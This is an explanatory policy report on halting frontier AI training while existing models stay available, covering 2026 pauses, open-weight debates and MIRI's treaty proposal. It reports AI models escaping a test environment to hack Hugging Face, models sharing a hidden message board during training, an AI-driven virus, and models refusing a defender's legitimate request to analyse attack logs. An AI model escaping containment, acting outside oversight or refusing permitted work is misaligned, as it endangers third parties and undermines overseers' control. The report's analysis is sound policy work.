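# Halting Frontier AI Development in an Emergency While Keeping Models Available

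## What counts as halting development and what counts as access

Halting frontier AI development means stopping the work that produces more capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The companies that build these models also sell access to them, and in 2026 companies and governments had reason to ask whether development could stop in an emergency while existing models stayed available.

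OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, faced a version of this problem in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had concluded that its unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing model development at that level. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Meanwhile, millions of people were using OpenAI's older models.

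The effects of a halt, and who bears them, depend on the stage of a model's life at which it applies. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and kept many research jobs involving Astra or cyber capabilities on pause until they could meet a tougher security standard. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to a company statement quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. None of these measures took a working model away from a customer. OpenAI lost time against its rivals, and people who would have used the new models sooner had to wait. If the danger had appeared in a model already on sale, the same pause would have left that model running.

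### The life of a model

Work on a model begins with research, in which engineers test new training methods, data and designs on a small scale and keep what works. This uses compute, the calculation that specialised chips perform. Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, name compute and better algorithms as main drivers of AI progress (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*). A ban on large training runs would therefore still allow progress through better algorithms.

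Next, in training, a program adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can copy, run and modify the model. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text. Post-training follows and often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in these stages.

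The developer's own staff are then the first to run the trained model to get outputs, which is called inference. They test it, write software with it and may use it to help build its successor. This last practice, automated AI research, is already substantial. Fudan University, summarising a document from the developer Anthropic, reports that Anthropic's Claude models had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's internal repositories as of May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, as the summary acknowledges, but the figure shows how much a model can do for its developer before any customer sees it. A rule that applies only at release would not cover this internal use.

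Most people first encounter a model at its hosted release, when the developer lets customers send requests to servers that it or a partner controls. The weights stay on those servers. Some developers also release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone may download them and run the model on their own machines. Many models never become open-weight, and some do so without a long hosted period first.

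These stages overlap. Developers keep post-training models already in service, for instance to repair their safeguards. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. An inspector who knew only that a data centre was running inference could not tell whether it was serving customers, training a new model or doing automated research. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat training, post-training and inference as separate things for an authority to restrict, and list uncontrolled automated research among the reasons for restricting inference.

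### Levels of access

Access to a model has four broad levels, from narrowest to widest: the developer's staff, vetted partners, everyone who signs up for a hosted service, and, once the weights are public, anyone. In June 2026, Anthropic used two of these levels at once, opening Claude Fable 5 to all users and restricting Claude Mythos 5 to partners in its Glasswing programme, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a staged release, a developer starts with a small vetted group and widens access as evidence of safety accumulates.

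At every level of access short of public weights, the developer can see what users do and stop them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives an example of each. The company required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it could study and block jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. It could also disable the model for every customer when a government order arrived. But someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model offline and alter it, and the developer may never know.

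"Keeping models available" can thus mean different things. A firm that subscribes to a hosted model can use it only while the provider is willing and legally able to serve it. A university with a copy of the weights can keep running the model without anyone's continued permission, as long as it has chips and electricity. A halt that guaranteed the subscriber's service might not help a researcher who wants to study a model's internals.

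### What can be stopped

Anthropic has announced limits on training, internal use and release. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not change the availability of current models. Amodei also announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of future models, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*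 that the company was also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

| What stops | Example | Does it take anything from current users? |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | The pretraining delay that Rojas describes | No. Better models arrive later |
| Capability research | The Astra and cyber workloads that, by Axios' account, OpenAI paused | No |
| Internal use for AI research | The 14-day wait that Lotz describes | No |
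| New releases, hosted or open-weight | The pause on general releases that Eadicicco reports | No, but they wait for a model that may already exist |
| Existing services | The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, announced by Anthropic | Yes, at once |

Only the last row involves taking away something people already have. The answers in the other rows apply to the day the halt begins, but a long halt could still hurt users. If it covered all post-training, developers could no longer fix newly discovered weaknesses in the models they were serving. A workable halt would probably need an exception for such repairs, and someone would have to check that they did not also make the models more capable.

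Pausing releases does not halt development. A company can keep its best model from the public and still use it to build a better one, without outsiders seeing the progress. A halt therefore has to cover models that exist only inside a company. Suspending access means removing a finished model from its users. This is separate from a halt, and either can happen without the other.

Some proposals use these terms differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a "Halt" as a worldwide moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems, lasting until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. It calls the legal and technical means of imposing a Halt an "Off Switch". *Taking control* (2023), an earlier proposal for a multinational AI consortium, used one "kill switch" for both development and deployment, but its emergency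 drills treated them as separate tasks. Regulators would time how long it took to halt a training run or to withdraw access to a deployed system.

Pacing is weaker than a halt and means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier capabilities improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and asks companies to take adequate time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also discloses the six-week delay. These are compatible if delaying one run counts as pacing, which seems a fair description. The summer's pauses also fit that description. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic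 had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) observes of the two companies' measures up to mid-August that "neither is stopping". No frontier developer has yet carried out a full halt, so the evidence on what a halt would do is indirect.

### What counts as an emergency

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, use "emergency" to mean an AI-caused event on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, which they translate as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They have two kinds of event in mind. Either a model gives malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or an AI system escapes its creators' control and gathers resources on its own to copy itself and amass power. Large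 cyberattacks also count as emergencies, and Barnett and colleagues include them when they discuss emergency shutdowns.

The two kinds of emergency call for different stops. If people are misusing a hosted model to cause mass harm, cancelling the next training run won't stop them, so the developer has to tighten the safeguards or suspend access. If a company loses control of a system during an internal test, its customers may have no part in the problem, and the urgent job is to find the machines running the system and turn them off. Barnett and colleagues judge this fairly straightforward when the system is confined to data centres, but are unsure whether it is technically possible once the system has spread to personal computers. A halt on development addresses neither immediate danger. It is meant to prevent developers from building a more capable model before anyone knows how to handle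 the latest one.

The Hugging Face breach was not an emergency by the standard of Zhang and colleagues. Amodei accepts that it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. So far, companies have paused because of warnings and forecasts. A government that waited for casualties could justify a halt more easily, but the halt would be less useful by then.

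### Dates

- **March 2023:** an open letter calls for a pause on giant AI experiments.
- **21 May 2024:** sixteen companies agree in Seoul not to "develop or deploy" models whose risks they cannot keep below set thresholds, as Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, reported.
- **12 June 2026:** Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a US government order. Fable returns to customers on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.
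- **28 July 2026:** more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies publish a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking for the tools to slow automated AI development.
- **12 September 2026:** the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorse a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounted.

### Four views and three questions of fact

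People who accept that AI carries serious risks still disagree about which of these stops to use. Some would keep powerful models widely available, including those with open weights, and distrust any power to withdraw them. Others would stop the training of stronger models and leave the existing ones in use. The heads of the large companies favour slowing development while they continue to serve customers. A fourth group would hold new models back from release or withdraw them when they prove dangerous.

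Much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions. The first is whether using existing models helps to build the next ones, through the revenue it brings in or the research the models do. If it helps a great deal, a halt that allows continued use will not fully stop development. The second is whether anyone can stop a model once its weights are public. If nobody can, no later emergency power will reverse a decision to publish them. The third is how long a halt could hold while rivals who have not joined it can use the models that remain available.

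## The case for keeping powerful models widely available

Four days before employees of AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026, a group of technology companies published their own. That letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asked American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on models that anyone can download. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they mostly sell closed models, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

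That letter defends open weights, but others who want powerful models to stay available are content with a hosted service that everyone can use. A spokesperson for OpenAI, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), described open source as part of "democratizing access", but only within a national framework for evaluating new models. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, also defended a hosted service, objecting to the loss of Claude Fable 5, which customers had been able to use for three days.

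People who ask only for hosted access accept that a provider can watch for abuse and ban users. Advocates of open weights object to depending on a provider at all. The AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls a closed provider's assurances of privacy and access "parchment guarantees", which someone who holds the weights does not need. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a middle position, "selective openness", partly so that decisions made now do not rule out safe open releases later. The difference matters in an emergency because a government could shut down a hosted service but could not recall published weights.

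### Power in a few hands

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made the political argument for open models in a speech at the United Nations in June 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He said that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and that every assistant has biases. If a handful of American and Chinese companies own all of them, he said, the result is "very dangerous for culture, linguistic diversity", political opinion and democracy. He wants many assistants for the same reason that people want many newspapers. Microsoft and the other companies that signed the July letter make an economic version of the argument, writing that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

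The events of June 2026 gave both versions some support. Anthropic had restricted the use of Fable 5 for building competing language models. Ng writes that the company first did this secretly, by weakening the model's answers for users it detected doing such research, and told users only after a backlash. The US government then required a licence for any foreign national to use the model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within two weeks, a company and a government had each decided who could do what with a leading model, without giving customers a say. LeCun compared the US order to a ban on the printing press, and TechCentral.ie quoted him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

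Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a position statement published by Anthropic. He agrees that open weights widen access and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and denies that Anthropic ever sought to ban them. He asks instead for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and speaks favorably of industry proposals to exempt weaker models developed by startups and universities.

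How far open weights spread power is also doubtful. Florian Brand, who works on open models, said in a podcast with Lambert, *Open models recap*, that just loading Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes a whole server of advanced Nvidia chips. Mozilla, a signatory of the letter, estimates that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about four percent of the money. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), thinks that power is moving to the software wrapped around a model, which controls what the model can see, remember and do. Open weights let many people use and adapt a model, but do much less to help them build the next one. Training a frontier model remains expensive, and few companies that can afford it will want to give the result away.

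All this counts against taking models away and against licences that only a large company can obtain, but less against a halt on training. A halt would leave every published model available and would stop the leading companies from moving further ahead while it lasted.

### The same tools for defenders

Microsoft and the other signatories argue that defenders need models about as capable as the advanced AI that attackers now use. In a recent example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which then tried to analyse the attack logs with closed frontier models. Those models refused on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself, as Axios reported. Brand called this "a horrible state to be in", because a company under attack had to use a weaker model. Lambert argued that if the United States kept its own companies from using the best Chinese open models, attackers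 elsewhere would keep improving and American defenders would not.

The example supports giving defenders access to powerful models, but not necessarily releasing the weights publicly. OpenAI or Anthropic could have verified Hugging Face's identity and lifted the refusals. Vetted programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing work this way, although a small firm in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

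Attackers can use open weights too. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark described a prototype computer virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. It used open-weight models to break into machines, then ran the models on those machines' own processors to plan further infections. Such a virus does not depend on a provider that could notice it and cut it off. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, but the research came from outside the company.

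Amodei's main objection concerns biology. The Anthropic statement raises the possibility that a capable model could help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while even the best defence would take years. Equal access to the model would then help defenders less than attackers. Amodei presents this as a worry that testing should settle.

#### The PHP flaws

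The cybersecurity argument had a practical test in October 2026, involving two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Each flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server without having an account there. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had found signs of one flaw in 2024, but PHP's maintainers took no action. In August 2026, a review by AI companies drew serious attention to both flaws. The maintainers struggled for months to agree on a repair because some of the options would have broken existing software and few people understood that part of the code well enough to help.

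Identifiers for the flaws leaked before the fix was due, so the project moved its release up to 21 October (EconoTimes, *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*, 2026). That day, governments and companies around the world took websites offline (Scribner, *Black October*, 2026), and Greig put the number in the hundreds. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely (EconoTimes, *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research*, 2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

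Supporters of wide access can point to OpenAI's claim, reported in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), that defenders found the danger before attackers did. The maintainers had left the older flaw alone partly because nobody knew how an attacker could use it to run code. Reviewers using AI showed that the danger was real.

Yet AI companies and security researchers made the discovery, and a programme of vetted access would have given them the same tools. The delay came in repairing the flaws, not finding them. Work on one flaw stalled and restarted over months for lack of agreement and specialists, and then every site owner had to install the update. Once word was out, anyone with a capable model could hunt for the same flaws during this delay, without needing anyone else's agreement. Attacks began within ninety minutes of a WordPress fix in July 2026, according to the title of UT Austin RSOC's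 *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, and a small organisation may not have read the warning by then.

On balance the case favours giving strong models to defenders early. It gives less support to releasing them to everyone on the same day.

### The marginal-risk test

Many defenders of open access judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the harm its release would add beyond what people could already cause with existing models and tools. A model that can explain how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if every library has a book on the subject. The AI Frontiers commentary applied this test in August 2025 and found little evidence that open models were raising catastrophic risk "over the baseline".

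Fable 5 was suspended in June after the government acted on a finding by Amazon researchers, who had used the model to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports Anthropic's response that any sufficiently capable model, including its own older Claude Opus 4.8, could have found the same vulnerability and written the code to exploit it. To check this claim, an assessor would give the same task to one group of attackers with Fable, one with Opus 4.8 or a rival model, and one with ordinary security software. If all three did about equally well, withdrawing Fable protected nobody from that attack. The assessor would then have to repeat the comparison on many other tasks, since Fable might find many vulnerabilities that the older model missed.

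How much risk a model appears to add can depend on the baseline it is compared with. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, includes in its baseline the automated bug-finding programs that security workers have used for years. One type, called a fuzzer, feeds a program large amounts of malformed input until something breaks. These tools already found flaws on a scale that no person could match, they were free to download, and defenders came to rely on them. On this view, language models continue an old trend. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the related question of whether closing off one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily.

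The test weakens when assessors compare each release only with the last one. Suppose that 1% of attempts at some attack succeed with today's tools, and that each new model makes success 20% more likely than the last. A regulator who allowed any increase below 25% would approve every release. After ten releases, about 6% of attempts would succeed, though no one would have decided that a sixfold increase was acceptable. These numbers are invented, but any run of small increases compounds in the same way. Comparing each release with the tools available on a fixed date would show the accumulated change. It would not show whether withholding the latest model still does any good, so a regulator needs both comparisons.

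The baseline can also include models that someone could still switch off. For example, Anthropic hosts Opus 4.8 and could withdraw it in an emergency. If another developer published the weights of an equally capable model, withdrawing Opus would no longer remove the capability, even though the release added nothing new on the day it happened.

At least one study has directly measured how much AI models help novices with biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Such a trial is much better evidence than a quiz, because laboratory work requires manual skill that a model can describe but not supply. The result supports the claim that chatbots had not yet put dangerous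 biology within a beginner's reach.

It is unclear how far the result extends. The participants used models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than 2026's models. They were novices, so the trial could not measure how much a model helps a trained biologist. In a trial of that size, with demanding tasks, a modest benefit could also fail to reach statistical significance. The trial is a reason to distrust confident claims about chatbots and bioweapons from 2025, but it provides little evidence about the models whose availability is now in dispute.

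### Faults that developers miss

Closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", according to the letter that Microsoft published. An independent researcher who has a model's weights can examine its internal workings, retrain it and look for behaviour that its developer overlooked or chose not to disclose. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". A large community does this kind of work. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models, according to AI Frontiers.

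Amodei does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The history of PHP, an open-source programming language, partly supports both views. Anyone could read its code, and outsiders did find flaws in it, but one flaw went unrepaired for about two years after the first signs. PHP's maintainers could at least send a correction to everyone who used the language. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but cannot make people who want the unsafe one replace their copies.

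Outsiders can also find faults in hosted models. The Amazon researchers did so with Fable, and Anthropic added new guardrails before it restored the service, so the change reached every customer. Some customers then complained that the model was refusing ordinary biology questions. They could not undo the change themselves, and open-weight advocates dislike this dependence on the developer.

Some faults escape both methods. Zvi recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed only after the Hugging Face break-in. No customer or downloader could have seen this, because it happened during training, to models OpenAI had not released. The argument from scrutiny is sound for finished models, but outsiders would need access inside the company to scrutinize development.

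### Time to adapt

Defenders of access also argue that people learn to live with a technology by using it. If a society gets each new capability soon after it appears, it can repair its weak points before the next one arrives, whereas restricting capabilities may leave it facing several at once when the restrictions fail. Kapoor and Narayanan make the second point when they call nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, "brittle" because it relies on a single barrier. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, with many institutions building their own defences. Their examples include rewards for reporting bugs, security testing for schools and hospitals, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

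They estimate that the public is at most a few months behind the best models, so restrictions can gain only a few months. They acknowledge that adaptation can be painful, recalling that teenagers knocked major shopping sites offline in the early years of the internet. They also admit that the US government has invested little in the resilience they recommend, so their argument depends on work that governments have mostly not begun.

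The policy analyst Samuel Hammond doubts that researchers will have time to test each new model and strengthen their defences before the next one arrives. In a reply to critics of the July pacing letter, which Zvi reprints, Hammond writes that human delays used to leave a gap between models for this work, but that the gap closes as AI takes over more of the research. Hammond extrapolated from a straight line fitted to past release dates and got a new frontier model every day by January 2027. However, Hammond questioned whether daily releases would make sense, and suspected that by then companies would keep new models private by default.

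If Hammond is even roughly right, exposure will not be gradual unless something slows development. A temporary halt that left existing models in use would give hospitals and software maintainers time to adjust to tools they could try. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose something close to this. If automated research passed an agreed danger threshold, companies would move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. They are not certain that such a slowdown would do more good than harm, and for now recommend only preparing for it.

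### Countries that lose access

Ng says that after the June order, officials in many capitals began discussing how to secure AI "that no one else can terminate". Ng expects them to act as governments did in earlier disputes. China's chip industry made slow progress until the United States restricted its supplies, and American efforts to find other sources of rare-earth minerals sped up after China threatened to cut them off. A country that controls access can use that power once or twice, but each use gives other countries a reason to stop depending on that country.

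Some governments and researchers are already looking for alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported in July that 29 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, had signed an agreement to establish an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. LeCun is promoting Project Tapestry, in which participants would train a shared model, each keeping its own data local and exchanging only the numbers learned from it. Its first workshop drew participants from India, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and several European countries, according to the speech in Belshaw.

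Other countries seem to have a real incentive to build alternatives, but outside China their ability to build a frontier model is unproven. A country that has signed an agreement or attended a workshop is still far from having one. LeCun concedes that most countries cannot build their own large language model, and that the models from those that can are good but not among the best. Ng also says it "remains to be seen" how well the alternatives will do.

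The argument also applies more strongly to suspensions than to halts. A foreign company that keeps the model it already uses has lost nothing yet, although it may worry about the next order. This is separate from the question of how long rivals, especially China, would take to catch up with developers who had stopped.

### Which brakes supporters of access would accept

People can support both wide access and a halt. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, was a founding member of an alliance that Nvidia launched in July to defend such models. The company's chief scientist signed the pacing letter, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and a supporter of open technology, would accept an emergency pause on large-scale computing hardware. The AI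 Frontiers commentary would let governments require outside evaluations before a frontier release, but it opposes a general rule that keeps open models behind closed ones.

Others see almost any proposal to slow AI development as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves and shut out competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of using fear to win regulations that only Anthropic could easily meet. Stratechery, Ben Thompson's technology newsletter, published the view that Amodei's pacing proposal was unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI". When the heads of the largest companies endorsed a slower pace in September, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In a post quoted by Berkowitz, Sacks wrote that if they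 did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

By that standard, Anthropic's later decision to delay a pretraining run counts in its favour, since the delay slowed its own work and put no obligation on a competitor. The suspicion remains, because a company might accept a small loss now in return for a favourable law later. But commercial interest doesn't show who is right, since both sides have one. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, as Axios observed, and closed-model companies earn more when there are fewer free alternatives.

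Whether a brake on AI development leads to regulatory capture depends largely on what it restricts. Requiring a licence for every release favours companies with lawyers and testing departments. A halt on the largest training runs would first affect the companies that Sacks accuses, though it could also preserve their lead over smaller ones. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* records a similar disagreement on the left about a moratorium on data centres. Holly Buck predicted that it would only change where development happens and "who is able to access AI services", while Aaron Regunberg defended it as the public's only means of forcing democratic control.

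Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who proposes emergency powers to say in advance where those powers would end, including whether they would cover open weights, the approval of every new model, or researchers who want to move abroad. They expect that without such limits the demands will grow as the models improve. A halt would meet much of that objection if it specified the training it covered, set a review date and did not restrict finished models, but an open-ended power to decide which models the public may use would not.

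## The case for stopping training while existing models stay in use

MIRI's technical governance team has written the most detailed plan for a halt of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that "halts dangerous AI capabilities advancement while preserving access to current, safe AI applications". The team defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They doubt that developers will learn to make such a system safe before they build one, and they want a halt that could last for decades.

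Scher and colleagues base their case on the risk of extinction. They expect humanity to survive most of the other dangers they list, including large cyberattacks and engineered viruses, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty's burdens. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely may find the burdens too great. But according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, even a government that only wanted to slow or steer AI development would need largely the same mechanisms.

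### Why the stop would come before training

Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting the size of training runs because inspectors can measure size in advance. Barnett adds that no clear warning marks the last safe moment. OpenAI did not know that its models could break out of a test environment and into Hugging Face until the models had done it.

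Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove that every copy is gone. Even a company that had deleted them all could not convince a rival government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies, because developers spread the weights over many machines and save checkpoints.

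Use is also much harder to police than training. By Barnett's figures, a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 advanced chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips by its size and electricity use, but they have little hope of finding every room with eight. MIRI's team concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, while training still needs a large, visible data centre.

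The point about deletion applies mainly between rival states. Within one country, a company that locks a dangerous model away has reduced the danger even if nobody can rule out another copy. A few chips can run one copy, but a large attack might need thousands of copies. Barnett grants that some dangerous uses may need the computing power of large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

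The plan also assumes the models already in use are safe enough to keep. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. Since then, Claude models have come to write most of Anthropic's code, so anyone relying on that judgement would first have to reassess it. If running existing models had become dangerous, halting training would no longer be enough.

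### The limits on training

The treaty sets its limits in training compute, counted in operations. The figure 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as many operations.

| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Allowed without approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if inspectors approve the run and can monitor it |
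| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, when the run continues training a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

A company planning a training run in the monitored band would give its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations to a technical body set up by the treaty. Inspectors from both the United States and China would be present at the data centre and would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

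The ban would apply to training runs below the 2025 frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, took about three times the permitted number of operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better algorithms would make every permitted run more powerful over time. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. Their own treaty would instead let people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

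The limit of 10²³ operations prevents developers from turning an old model into a much stronger one but leaves some room for repairs. A developer could retrain a model against a new jailbreak without approval if the job took fewer than 10²² operations, and with inspectors watching if it took between 10²² and 10²³. The technical body could also authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe.

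### Finding the chips and watching them

These limits would have little effect if a country could train models in secret. Scher and colleagues would therefore require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each country would have 120 days to find, register and start monitoring its clusters. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

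The number 16 follows from the training limits. At half their full speed, which is realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the chip limit could therefore reach the monitored range quickly but would need years to break the ban. A lower chip limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

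The search would have to reach well beyond the famous companies. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed to print them. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy these chips, which would give governments a reason to join. A user's continued access to existing models could therefore depend on whether their government had signed.

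Inspectors would have to work out whether chips were training models or running them. With the methods of 2025, chips that are training a model exchange far more data with one another than chips that are running one. An operator could therefore connect its chips with slow cables, which would let them serve customers but not train a large model efficiently. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to check that its records were accurate.

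Two developments weaken the slow-cable method. Reinforcement learning can look like ordinary use, because so much of it is inference. Barnett also notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train one model across distant clusters that communicate little. The treaty would ban further research on these methods, but it could not withdraw what researchers have already published.

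### Research limits and checks between states

Limits on training runs do not stop progress through better algorithms, so the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models and into more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

The United States and China would each use their own satellites and intelligence agencies to check the other's compliance, and both would receive everything the technical body learned. Whistleblowers could report hidden projects and receive asylum abroad. Either country could request an inspection of a suspected site. If the treaty's council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours.

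However, the council decides by consensus and would at first have only the United States and China as members, so each could block an inspection on its own soil. The other side could draw conclusions from a refusal, but the inspectors would still not get in. To make up for such gaps, Scher and colleagues rely on national intelligence agencies and the threat of punishment. Penalties would begin with sanctions and could escalate, as a last resort, to sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

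During a halt, people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues list running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of the monitored chips. Barnett expects societies to become more dependent on AI, which would make any restraint harder to accept, and argues that a halt would meet less political resistance if it left current services running.

### Which measures would users notice?

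Barnett and colleagues list 35 interventions that could support a halt and grade each for technological readiness. "High" means no technical hurdle remains, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means the idea lacks a working prototype or important parts of it are still undefined. Many of the interventions' effects on the public are easy to work out, although the list is not sorted by them.

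| Measure | Readiness | Effect on people who use existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres | High | None |
| Limiting the compute used in training | High | None, except that better models do not arrive |
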